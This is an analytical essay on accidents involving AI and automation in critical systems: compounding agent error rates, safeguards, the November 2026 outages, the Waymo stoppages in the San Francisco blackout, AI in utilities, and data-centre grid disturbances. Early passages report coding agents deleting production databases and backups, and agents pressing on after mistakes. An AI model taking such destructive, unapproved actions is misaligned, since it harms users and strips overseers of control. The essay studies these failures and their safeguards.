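An agent that seldom makes a mistake can still be dangerous if it acts often enough. Let *e* be the chance that any one action is a serious mistake, and *n* the number of actions. The chance that a single action goes right is 1 − *e*. If mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that all the actions go right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one serious mistake is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one mistake per 1,000 actions on average, 100 actions all go right with a probability of 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of trouble. The chance rises quickly with the number of actions:

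| Chance of a serious mistake per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 actions, the agent could make a serious mistake only about once in 100,000.

The same arithmetic applies to all of an agent's users together. If 10,000 firms each let an agent take 1,000 actions, and one action in a million wrongly deletes a database, about ten firms will lose a database. Most users would never see such a failure, but the press would regularly have one to report. A few alarming stories are therefore little help in estimating the error rate, and the published accounts of these three incidents don't give one.

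Real mistakes are not independent. An agent that has mistaken the production database for a test copy will probably repeat the error in its next ten commands, and Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. If mistakes cluster, the formula overstates how often jobs fail and understates how severe the failures are.

### What approval and rollback change

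Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 actions. Over 1,000 actions, with no safeguards, the chance of lasting damage is 63%. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of those mistakes before they take effect brings the chance down to about 10%. If there is no reviewer, but people can undo 19 in 20 of the mistakes in time, the chance is about 5%. With both, it is about 0.5%, provided that the mistakes the reviewer misses are no harder to undo than the others.

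Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the number of its actions that can do damage. If the agent works on a copy and only ten of its 1,000 actions touch production, the chance of damage is about 1% before any review. This also reduces the risk of automation bias, since a reviewer can give ten commands more thought than 1,000. Limiting permissions seems the most useful of the safeguards because it doesn't depend on anybody staying alert. Governments have made little progress on it. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating AI risks, constraining permissions and controlling deployment.

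Rollback fails if the agent can also destroy the means of recovery. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the database and its attached backups, a common-cause failure. Rollback also depends on users knowing that it exists, which Lemkin apparently did not, and noticing the damage in time. If an agent deletes something at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion ends at six on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen.

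PocketOS's customers lost 30 hours even though the restoration succeeded. In a hospital, a similar loss could be serious, because a pump might give a dose while a deleted prescription record was missing, and restoring the record would not undo the dose. Actions that cannot be undone need approval beforehand, or a hard limit on what the agent can order.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a run of failures hit far larger systems, and many people suspected AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. In a separate event, hackers breached an unclassified CIA system, according to an unnamed source.

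| Date | Organisation | What failed | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other workplace tools | A dormant defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and communications | A router installation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were late | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
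| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

Even some of the dates are uncertain, since *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* (Greenbaum, 2026) puts Microsoft's failure on 12 November.

The Microsoft outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) says the defect arrived in a July update and had no effect until November, when the gateway servers that handle incoming traffic lost 14% of their capacity just as Teams switched to backup systems. The resulting cascade knocked out more than 80% of the affected servers. Microsoft said the outage did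 not stem from "AI / agents". It did not say what the July update was meant to fix, so outsiders can't tell whether AI had found the original flaw.

The FAA's failure has the fullest explanation, and it doesn't involve AI. The agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). They tried again on 13 November. The router was still hard to configure because of a flaw in a fibre-optic line, but a technician forced the installation through. A flood of messages then spread over a backup copper line and across the network.

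L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. At about 3:30 p.m., the instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Airlines cancelled 16,000 flights, according to AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill*.

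This incident lends some support to Amazon's argument, since a person with enough access stopped the country's air traffic without an AI agent. The safeguards for AI agents also apply to people. Requiring a second engineer to approve any installation that had already failed once might have prevented the shutdown. The FAA responded with a rollback, suspending further installations and disabling the 68 routers of that kind already in place (Moon, 2026, *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*).

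### Hurried patches for flaws found by AI

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. AI models now find security flaws much faster than before, and attackers have similar tools, so organisations hurry to install patches for those flaws. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If one fix in 2,000 broke something important, and fixes failed independently, 170 fixes would cause a breakdown about 8% of the time and 1,400 about 50% of the time. The failure rate is invented, and no organisation needs every fix that Microsoft issues, but the risk grows with the number of fixes even if each is as good as before, and haste probably makes each one worse.

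The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that patching after October's alert about PHP, a programming language many websites use, had left some systems unable to restart, including some at the NSA. The agency's phrase, "scheduled routine maintenance", is compatible with his account.

The evidence is thinner for the banks. Stanciuc cites a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the bank outages to botched patches. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his office may have been relying on the same talks, and the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation.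 JPMorgan Chase's "software bug" could have come from a patch or been there for years.

Specialists disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. If so, approval offers less protection than calculated above. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks some disruption is necessary, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. The comparison is fair for one organisation, but road authorities don't usually close every bridge in the same week, whereas a flaw in widely used software pushes thousands of organisations to make the same repair at once.

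The NSA outage is not a critical-system accident as defined here, because nobody has shown that an AI system made an error or that anyone misused one. The AI may have found a real flaw, as intended, and people may then have broken something while fixing it. The outage does fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about the conditions that precede an accident. A more accurate AI model could lead to more such outages by finding more flaws to patch.

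More capacity to test patches would help, but a long delay gives attackers time to use the flaw being patched. A reasonable compromise is to install an urgent patch on a small share of machines, watch them for a few hours, and keep the old version ready to restore. This would catch a patch that stops computers from restarting, though probably not a defect like Microsoft's, which lay dormant for months.

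## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's doubtful actions works only while enough people are free to answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, and driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in the streets, some of them waiting for a reply from remote staff. The waiting cars did damage by standing still until approval came, unlike the coding agents that deleted databases without approval.

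### From the substation fire to the suspension of service

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E caused the main outage. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked around two hours later at roughly 130,000 customers, according to T&D World's *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers* (2025). PG&E's update the next morning is consistent with that peak, listing about 110,000 customers as restored and 21,000 as still without power. KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025) gave a slightly lower peak of about 125,000. The official accounts give no count of the traffic signals that went dark, and eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reported only that far more junctions lost power than Waymo's system usually handles.

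The fullest account of how the cars behaved is Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than usual to remote staff, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly five hours after the main outage began.

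The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments. It describes three times a Waymo car obstructed the fire department. At 2:20 p.m. the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found one blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in. At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out and encountered a disabled one on its route. Staff rang Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a building fire soon after 5:30, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a car blocking all of Grant Avenue stopped another. A dispatcher who rang about it was still on hold at 5:53.

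The ambulance's delay is well documented, but SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient, so it is unclear whether the delay caused any injury. The surge in requests cannot explain the first obstruction, which happened more than two hours earlier.

### How many cars stopped

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a city hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure is almost certainly a count of stops, with some cars counted more than once, because only 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at any point between noon and 11 p.m. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

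| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of two minutes or more, noon to 11 p.m. | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that someone had to retrieve | At least 63 | SFCTA |
| Incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42, against 6 the Saturday before | SFMTA |
| Reported incidents of blocked public transport | 7, with one vehicle delayed 41 minutes | SFMTA |
| Fire department responses obstructed | 3 | SFMTA |

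The 1,593 stops average nearly two per car. The CPUC defines such a stop as one where the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argued that nobody can be sure of that without reviewing each case, and that some stops had ordinary causes such as a congested merge. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but a stop counts as resolved whether it lasted three minutes or 40. Waymo treats the times and places of the stops as confidential. It at first withheld even the total, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and released it three weeks later.

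The city's figure of 42 is probably too low because it leaves out complaints that gave no location and cases that transport controllers mentioned aloud but nobody wrote down. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

### How the queue grew

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. In some cases a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days after the power cut, that it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The power cut caused what Waymo called a concentrated spike in requests, which led to a backlog. Early press reports also mentioned failed mobile networks, which could have cut the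 cars off from the remote workers, but Waymo's explanation is based on the number of requests.

It is unclear how many people were answering them. Ground News' *Waymo Execs Testify at San Francisco City Hall*, a digest of local coverage, reports that Waymo told the March hearing that about 70 dispatchers at a call centre in the Philippines help its global fleet. But according to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the hearing to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

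The numbers in the following example are therefore invented. Suppose ten remote workers look after 800 cars, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening 12 requests arrive each minute, so the workers are busy 60% of the time. Then the power fails and 25 arrive each minute, five more than the workers can handle:

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car that asks | Time to clear the queue if requests then fall to 10 a minute |
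|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

If *a* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *s*, then after *t* minutes (*a* − *s*)*t* cars are waiting. If requests then drop to *b* a minute, the queue takes (*a* − *s*)*t* / (*s* − *b*) minutes to clear. Requests continue after the service is suspended, because the cars still have to cross dark junctions to reach a parking place. If requests fell only to 15 a minute, a backlog built up over an hour would take another hour to clear. Something similar may have happened in San Francisco, where reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

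The example is simplified. On a real street, a waiting car cannot send a second request, so the queue cannot be longer than the fleet. But each stopped car also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis.

Ten workers are enough when cars ask for help independently of one another. An average of 120 requests then arrive in ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 11 (the square root of 120, on the usual model of random arrivals). The workers can answer 200 in that time, more than seven standard deviations above the average, so chance alone would almost never overwhelm them. But a power cut makes every car in the area more likely to ask at the same moment, and a manager could not learn from years of ordinary evenings how many requests that would produce. A fallback sized for isolated faults fails in this way when one fault affects many cars at once. This is a common-cause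 failure in which the cars all depend on the same human helpers.

The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that the same surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. Firefighters therefore had to move cars by hand on a day when the fire department received 801 calls, compared with its usual 507.

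Waymo described the outage to the CPUC as a novel challenge. Its size may have been new, but dispatchers had already had trouble with the company's hotline. During an earlier emergency in the city, on 8 June 2025, they made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in all, and according to SFMTA the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the December stoppage an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025). The queue supports his view, since the cars were doing what Waymo had designed them to do.

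### Human drivers and the cars' ordinary record

Waymo counted more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals by its fleet that Saturday, including repeat crossings of the same junction. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, each during a different crossing, more than three quarters of the crossings involved no two-minute wait. Over the day as a whole, the cars could usually cope with a dark signal, though they did worse after 5 p.m.

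Waymo listed erratic behaviour by other drivers among the causes of its cars' stops that evening. Police had to direct traffic at junctions. The city counted obstructions by driverless cars but published no matching count for ordinary cars, so nobody can say which kind blocked more ambulances per vehicle. SFMTA acknowledged that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, and that the large majority of that day's emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars.

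For ordinary traffic, Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety, but its post gives no crash rates, and the company has an interest in making the claim. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, urged Waymo to be much more forthcoming. It cited recent cases in which the company's cars had killed two pets and failed to stop for school buses, though these are too few to establish a rate.

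Crash statistics do not cover what happened on 20 December. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anyone adds nothing to the number of crashes per mile. Driverless cars could easily be safer than human drivers on nearly every day of the year and still make a citywide emergency worse. A city deciding how many to allow needs evidence on both their everyday safety and their behaviour in emergencies.

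### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo made two changes to reduce the queue. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both would work in the invented example. If an alert had led managers to act after ten minutes instead of an hour, 50 cars would have been waiting instead of 300. If marking the region had cut requests by a quarter, from 25 a minute to about 19, the staff could have kept up.

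The drawback of the second change is that more cars will cross dark junctions without a person checking. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the remote workers used to tell a car not to go. More remote staff would avoid the problem if they could start within minutes. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

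Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking to address. The city disagreed and asked the state to require joint exercises with public agencies, disclosure of where cars stop and for how long, and emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet.

The strictest new rules came from another regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet. California DMV's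 *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that a draft of the rules was open for comment from April 2025, eight months before the power cut. The DMV revised the text again in January 2026, so the power cut could have influenced the final version.

The 30-second rule directly addresses the hotline. The two-minute rule may achieve less, since a car waiting for a remote worker's answer or boxed in by traffic cannot leave on command. The DMV's announcement mentions qualifications and training for remote staff but no minimum staffing level.

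The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has moved more slowly. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and vehicle design. It has no section on emergency planning, although the proceeding remains open.

### Later stoppages

On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a park in the north of San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reported no injuries. Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped, because the cause was congestion. The incident showed that many cars could still become stranded together more than six months after the power cut.

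A storm on 18 November 2026 was a closer test of emergency management. Several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). According to Waymo, staff had watched the storm approach and taken some cars off the road before the company suspended rides at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). That was a better response than the one in December 2025, but forecasts had given the company time to prepare, which a substation fire would not.

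The DMV had already restricted Waymo that month for a different reason. From 11 November it barred the company from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions near the site on Highway 101 (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

None of these events tested the blackout fix, and a failure would matter more as Waymo expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) counted 15 US cities with Waymo service in August and described cars still meeting situations for which they have no scripted response. If one pool of remote workers serves all those cities, a power cut in San Francisco could also leave cars waiting in the others.

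## AI in the running of electricity and water systems

A substation fire stopped San Francisco's robotaxis, which depended on the electricity network but did not help run it. Electricity and water companies now use AI in their own operations, where a mistake could cut off or contaminate the supply. They use it mostly to predict and advise, and less often to control equipment directly, though some operators are moving towards direct control.

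### Operational technology and where AI fits in

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. A controller in a pumping station may close a valve within seconds of receiving a wrong figure, leaving less time to correct the error than if the figure were in an office file. If the valve closes too fast, the moving water can burst the main, which will need physical repair even if the software is restored from a backup.

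In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance on AI in such systems, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, along with the FBI and the NSA. It places AI in the layers of the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing up an industrial network:

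| Layer | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training AI |
| 1. Local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Simple models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2. Local supervision | Operators' screens and control systems for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
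| 3. Site-wide supervision | Systems that record and oversee a whole plant | Maintenance predictions, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5. Business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents that improve office work |

The AI in the lower layers is mostly predictive, meaning it learns from past measurements to forecast values or flag unusual ones. Large language models are usually used only in the office layers. Utilities use AI to forecast demand, according to HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. Grid operators need these forecasts to decide which power stations to have ready. On a grid with 100,000 megawatts of demand, a forecast 3% too low means reserve plants must supply 3,000 megawatts at short notice. Human forecasters also make mistakes, which is one reason grids keep reserves.

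Robert M. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that grids and factories are moving AI into the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring, deciding and adjusting. Some operators, whom he calls early adopters, are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms, but he doesn't say how many. A utility may also acquire AI without looking for it. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it.

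### From a faulty chlorine sensor to the tap

Suppose a water plant adds chlorine to kill germs and aims to leave 1.0 milligram per litre in the treated water. Its chlorine sensor drifts, so that its reading becomes too high by a further 0.1 each week. An AI system recommends whatever dose keeps the reading at 1.0. After eight weeks the screen still shows 1.0, but the water contains only 0.2.

A technician who tested a sample by hand could catch the sensor's error in the first few weeks. A second sensor would also help, unless it drifted in the same direction, as one of the same model installed on the same day might. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, an experienced operator might notice that the water no longer smells of chlorine.

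If nobody catches the sensor's error, the AI relies on the faulty reading and recommends a slightly lower chlorine dose each week. Other data could expose the error by showing that chlorine use keeps falling while the flow and source water stay the same. A fixed minimum dose that the AI cannot alter would limit the drop even if nobody noticed the trend.

The recommendation then goes to an operator, who has approved dozens like it and approves this one without checking it. Each change is small, so today's figure alone wouldn't reveal much. A better screen would show the total change since somebody last tested the sensor.

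Finally, the control system lowers the dose and poorly disinfected water flows towards people's homes. A separate alarm with its own sensor could stop the flow and return the plant to conventional control or manual dosing. If this also fails, the company can only warn people to boil their water, by which time some will already have drunk it.

If the AI sets the dose itself, the operator no longer approves it. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because they can produce plausible but false data.

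### Why operators stop checking

Overreliance on AI advice can start as a reasonable response to good advice. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and checking each recommendation takes two minutes. An operator who checks them all will spend about 33 hours for every error found. If the AI improves to one error in 10,000, the figure rises to about 333 hours, and few managers would pay for that much checking.

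A more accurate AI system can be safer even if operators stop checking it. If the first system makes one bad recommendation in 1,000 and operators catch half of them, one in 2,000 gets through, compared with one in 10,000 from the better system with no checking. But an error nobody is looking for may last longer, and in a water plant the harm depends on how long it lasts.

False warnings from AI cause the opposite problem, because operators may start to ignore them. Suppose an AI system monitors pumps, and one check in 1,000 involves a real fault. The system detects 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy pumps. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, so it gives 95 correct warnings and 1,998 false ones. Although the system detects nearly all faults, only about one warning in 22 is real, and an operator who has inspected 21 healthy pumps may ignore the next warning. CISA advises operators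 to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults before they rely on a system.

CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Regular shifts without the AI would preserve those skills but make operations somewhat less efficient. A company could also plant a few wrong recommendations in a training simulator, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. This would measure how often operators miss an error, which the guidance does not report.

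### What the joint guidance asks of utilities

The guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Of the specific measures, a one-way flow of data probably gives the most protection. The plant sends measurements to the AI system, which has no standing access to the control network. A malfunctioning AI system therefore cannot open a valve directly, though an operator could still open one on its bad advice.

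CISA also asks operators to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to running without AI, and to negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off. It recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, investigators could find a changed setting and be unable to tell who or what changed it.

All of this advice is voluntary. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. It also leaves open whether tools for explaining an AI system's decisions are good enough for this setting. Large utilities can probably follow much of the advice, but a small-town water company with a handful of staff may struggle to test a model, audit a supplier and practise manual operation.

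Earlier US policy divided the subject differently. A 2023 presidential order required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess the risks of AI, according to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security sorted those risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI's design and implementation. The chlorine case fits the third category, although "design and implementation" poorly describes an operator who has stopped checking a system that usually works.

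Two of the three categories, and much of the later policy work, concern attacks. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes 18 recommendations, mainly in response to attackers who use AI. It also calls for making the ability to keep operating through disruptions a central aim of AI security policy. Being able to run a plant by hand, for example, helps after an accident as well as after a criminal attack.

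### How many accidents are on record

Well-documented accidents in which AI was controlling a utility are hard to find. CISA illustrates its advice with a fictional generator, and Lee warns of two failure scenarios but names no such accident. The scarcity could mean that the technology is safe, that few utilities let AI control anything, or that nobody recognises or reports the accidents.

Low adoption probably explains much of the clean record so far, since much of the AI in CISA's examples only predicts or advises. It also makes that record weak evidence of safety. Suppose AI had controlled 100 water plants for two years without an accident. If each plant had a 1.5% chance of an accident per year, the chance of no accidents over those 200 plant-years would be 0.985^200, or about 5%. The absence of accidents would therefore be good evidence only against rates higher than 1.5%. If 10,000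 plants then adopted the same system, a 1.5% rate would mean about 150 accidents a year.

Poor records weaken the evidence further. Lee writes that after an incident too many organisations cannot establish what happened, when or why, because they don't monitor their operational technology well enough. He sells such monitoring and so has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible. In the chlorine case, the log would show that an operator approved every change, and an investigator might well record the cause as human error or a bad sensor.

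The safety explanation has the least support, at least for emergencies. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises that go beyond their training assumptions. They recommend bounded autonomy, in which AI acts alone only within set limits. Waymo's cars showed a similar weakness in the San Francisco power cut. Years of normal operation at a water plant would not show how its AI would behave in a flood.

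### Failures that AI prevents

Utilities have good reasons to want AI. Pumps and transformers wear out, and people miss the early signs. In a fictional case from CISA, an operator wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days in advance, cut downtime by 25% and reduce maintenance costs by 15%. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, utilities already use AI to help balance load and detect unusual behaviour on the grid. A utility that refuses AI for fear of an accident may keep having breakdowns that AI would have prevented.

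The 25% and 15% are targets in an invented example, so they don't show what AI achieves in practice. The balance of benefit and harm also depends on which failures AI prevents and which it causes. If AI prevented ten pump breakdowns a year at a water company but caused one contamination every 20 years, it would prevent 200 breakdowns for each contamination. It could still do more harm than good, because most pumps have a spare.

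The company does not have to accept both, however. A system that predicts pump failures needs data but no control over the chlorine. Much of the preventive benefit comes from uses of this kind, so the argument that AI prevents failures is stronger for monitoring than for control. A false prediction can still lead a company to replace a good part or shut down a working machine.

### The Carnegie case for acting early

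In December 2026, three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, argued in *Load-Bearing* that utilities are repeating with AI a mistake they made with the internet (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with many cyber threats ever since. The researchers think the stakes are higher with AI, because the failure of an AI-enabled control system could cut off power or water.

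They argue for acting now because AI is difficult and expensive to remove or correct once a utility has built it into its operations. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They see the present boom as an opportunity, because investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost of making it more resilient.

The comparison with the 1990s is strongest on timing. A water company can easily require a manual override in a contract it has not yet signed, but it will pay much more to add one after its experienced operators have retired. The comparison is weaker on the nature of the danger, because internet connections let outsiders reach equipment that used to be isolated, whereas an AI can give a bad recommendation without any outsider being involved. Better defences against intruders wouldn't prevent that.

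Pendleton and colleagues take their remedies from established practice for reducing the risks of new technology. They want federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to put these remedies in place before AI becomes too embedded to change. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI depends on, so that the failure of one component doesn't spread. A stress test might involve disconnecting a utility's AI supplier for a day to find out what stops working.

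One objection to early action is that rules written for the AI of 2026 may work badly for the AI of 2030. This applies to detailed requirements for testing models, but much less to a fixed minimum dose or a crew who can run the pumps by hand, because both would be useful however AI changed.

### The Northern Virginia load loss of July 2024

Pendleton and colleagues point out that utilities and AI depend on each other, since AI needs data centres, which need power and water. A utility whose AI runs in a distant data centre could lose access to it during the power cut it was meant to help manage. Data centres can also disturb the grid that supplies them.

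The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, examined one such disturbance in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried several times to switch it back on, which is useful when a fault is temporary. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another voltage dip. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds, and the line's protection worked properly each time.

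Data centres switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and many return to the grid as soon as it recovers. But some also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, stay on backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. In this case, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres.

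A sudden loss of demand is a problem because generation must match consumption at every moment. When many customers disconnect at once, the generators speed up, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles a second. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In July 2024 the frequency reached only 60.047, and voltage reached 7% above its nominal level before operators lowered it by disconnecting voltage-support equipment. NERC found no serious danger in that event, but observed that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of power stations and not of so many customers.

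This was a common-cause failure, because separate sites reacted to the same dips under similar rules. Each owner's rule made sense for protecting its own computers, but the owners had no reason to consider what would happen if their neighbours used the same one. No AI system made an error, so this was not a critical-system accident, and it fits none of the Homeland Security categories. NERC also did not separate AI from the data centres' other work.

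If the utility had set its equipment to wait more than a minute between rounds of attempts to restore the line, no minute would have contained three dips, and most of the sites would probably have returned to the grid. NERC advised grid companies to consider this timing when they set their own equipment.

### A larger loss in 2026 and the new rules

In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies recommendations about large computing loads. The companies' responses showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures, so in May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It was the third alert at that level in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). In an earlier draft of the alert (NERC, 2026),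 NERC acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the load losses.

The alert listed seven "essential actions", including modelling how data centres respond to dips, testing new sites before they open, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to act.

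On 22 July, before those reports were due, Virginia had a far larger loss of demand. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, reported that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. In another common-cause failure, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to their own generators. The failure then cascaded, because the drop in demand raised the voltage and the high voltage caused a second group, which had been drawing 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid as well.

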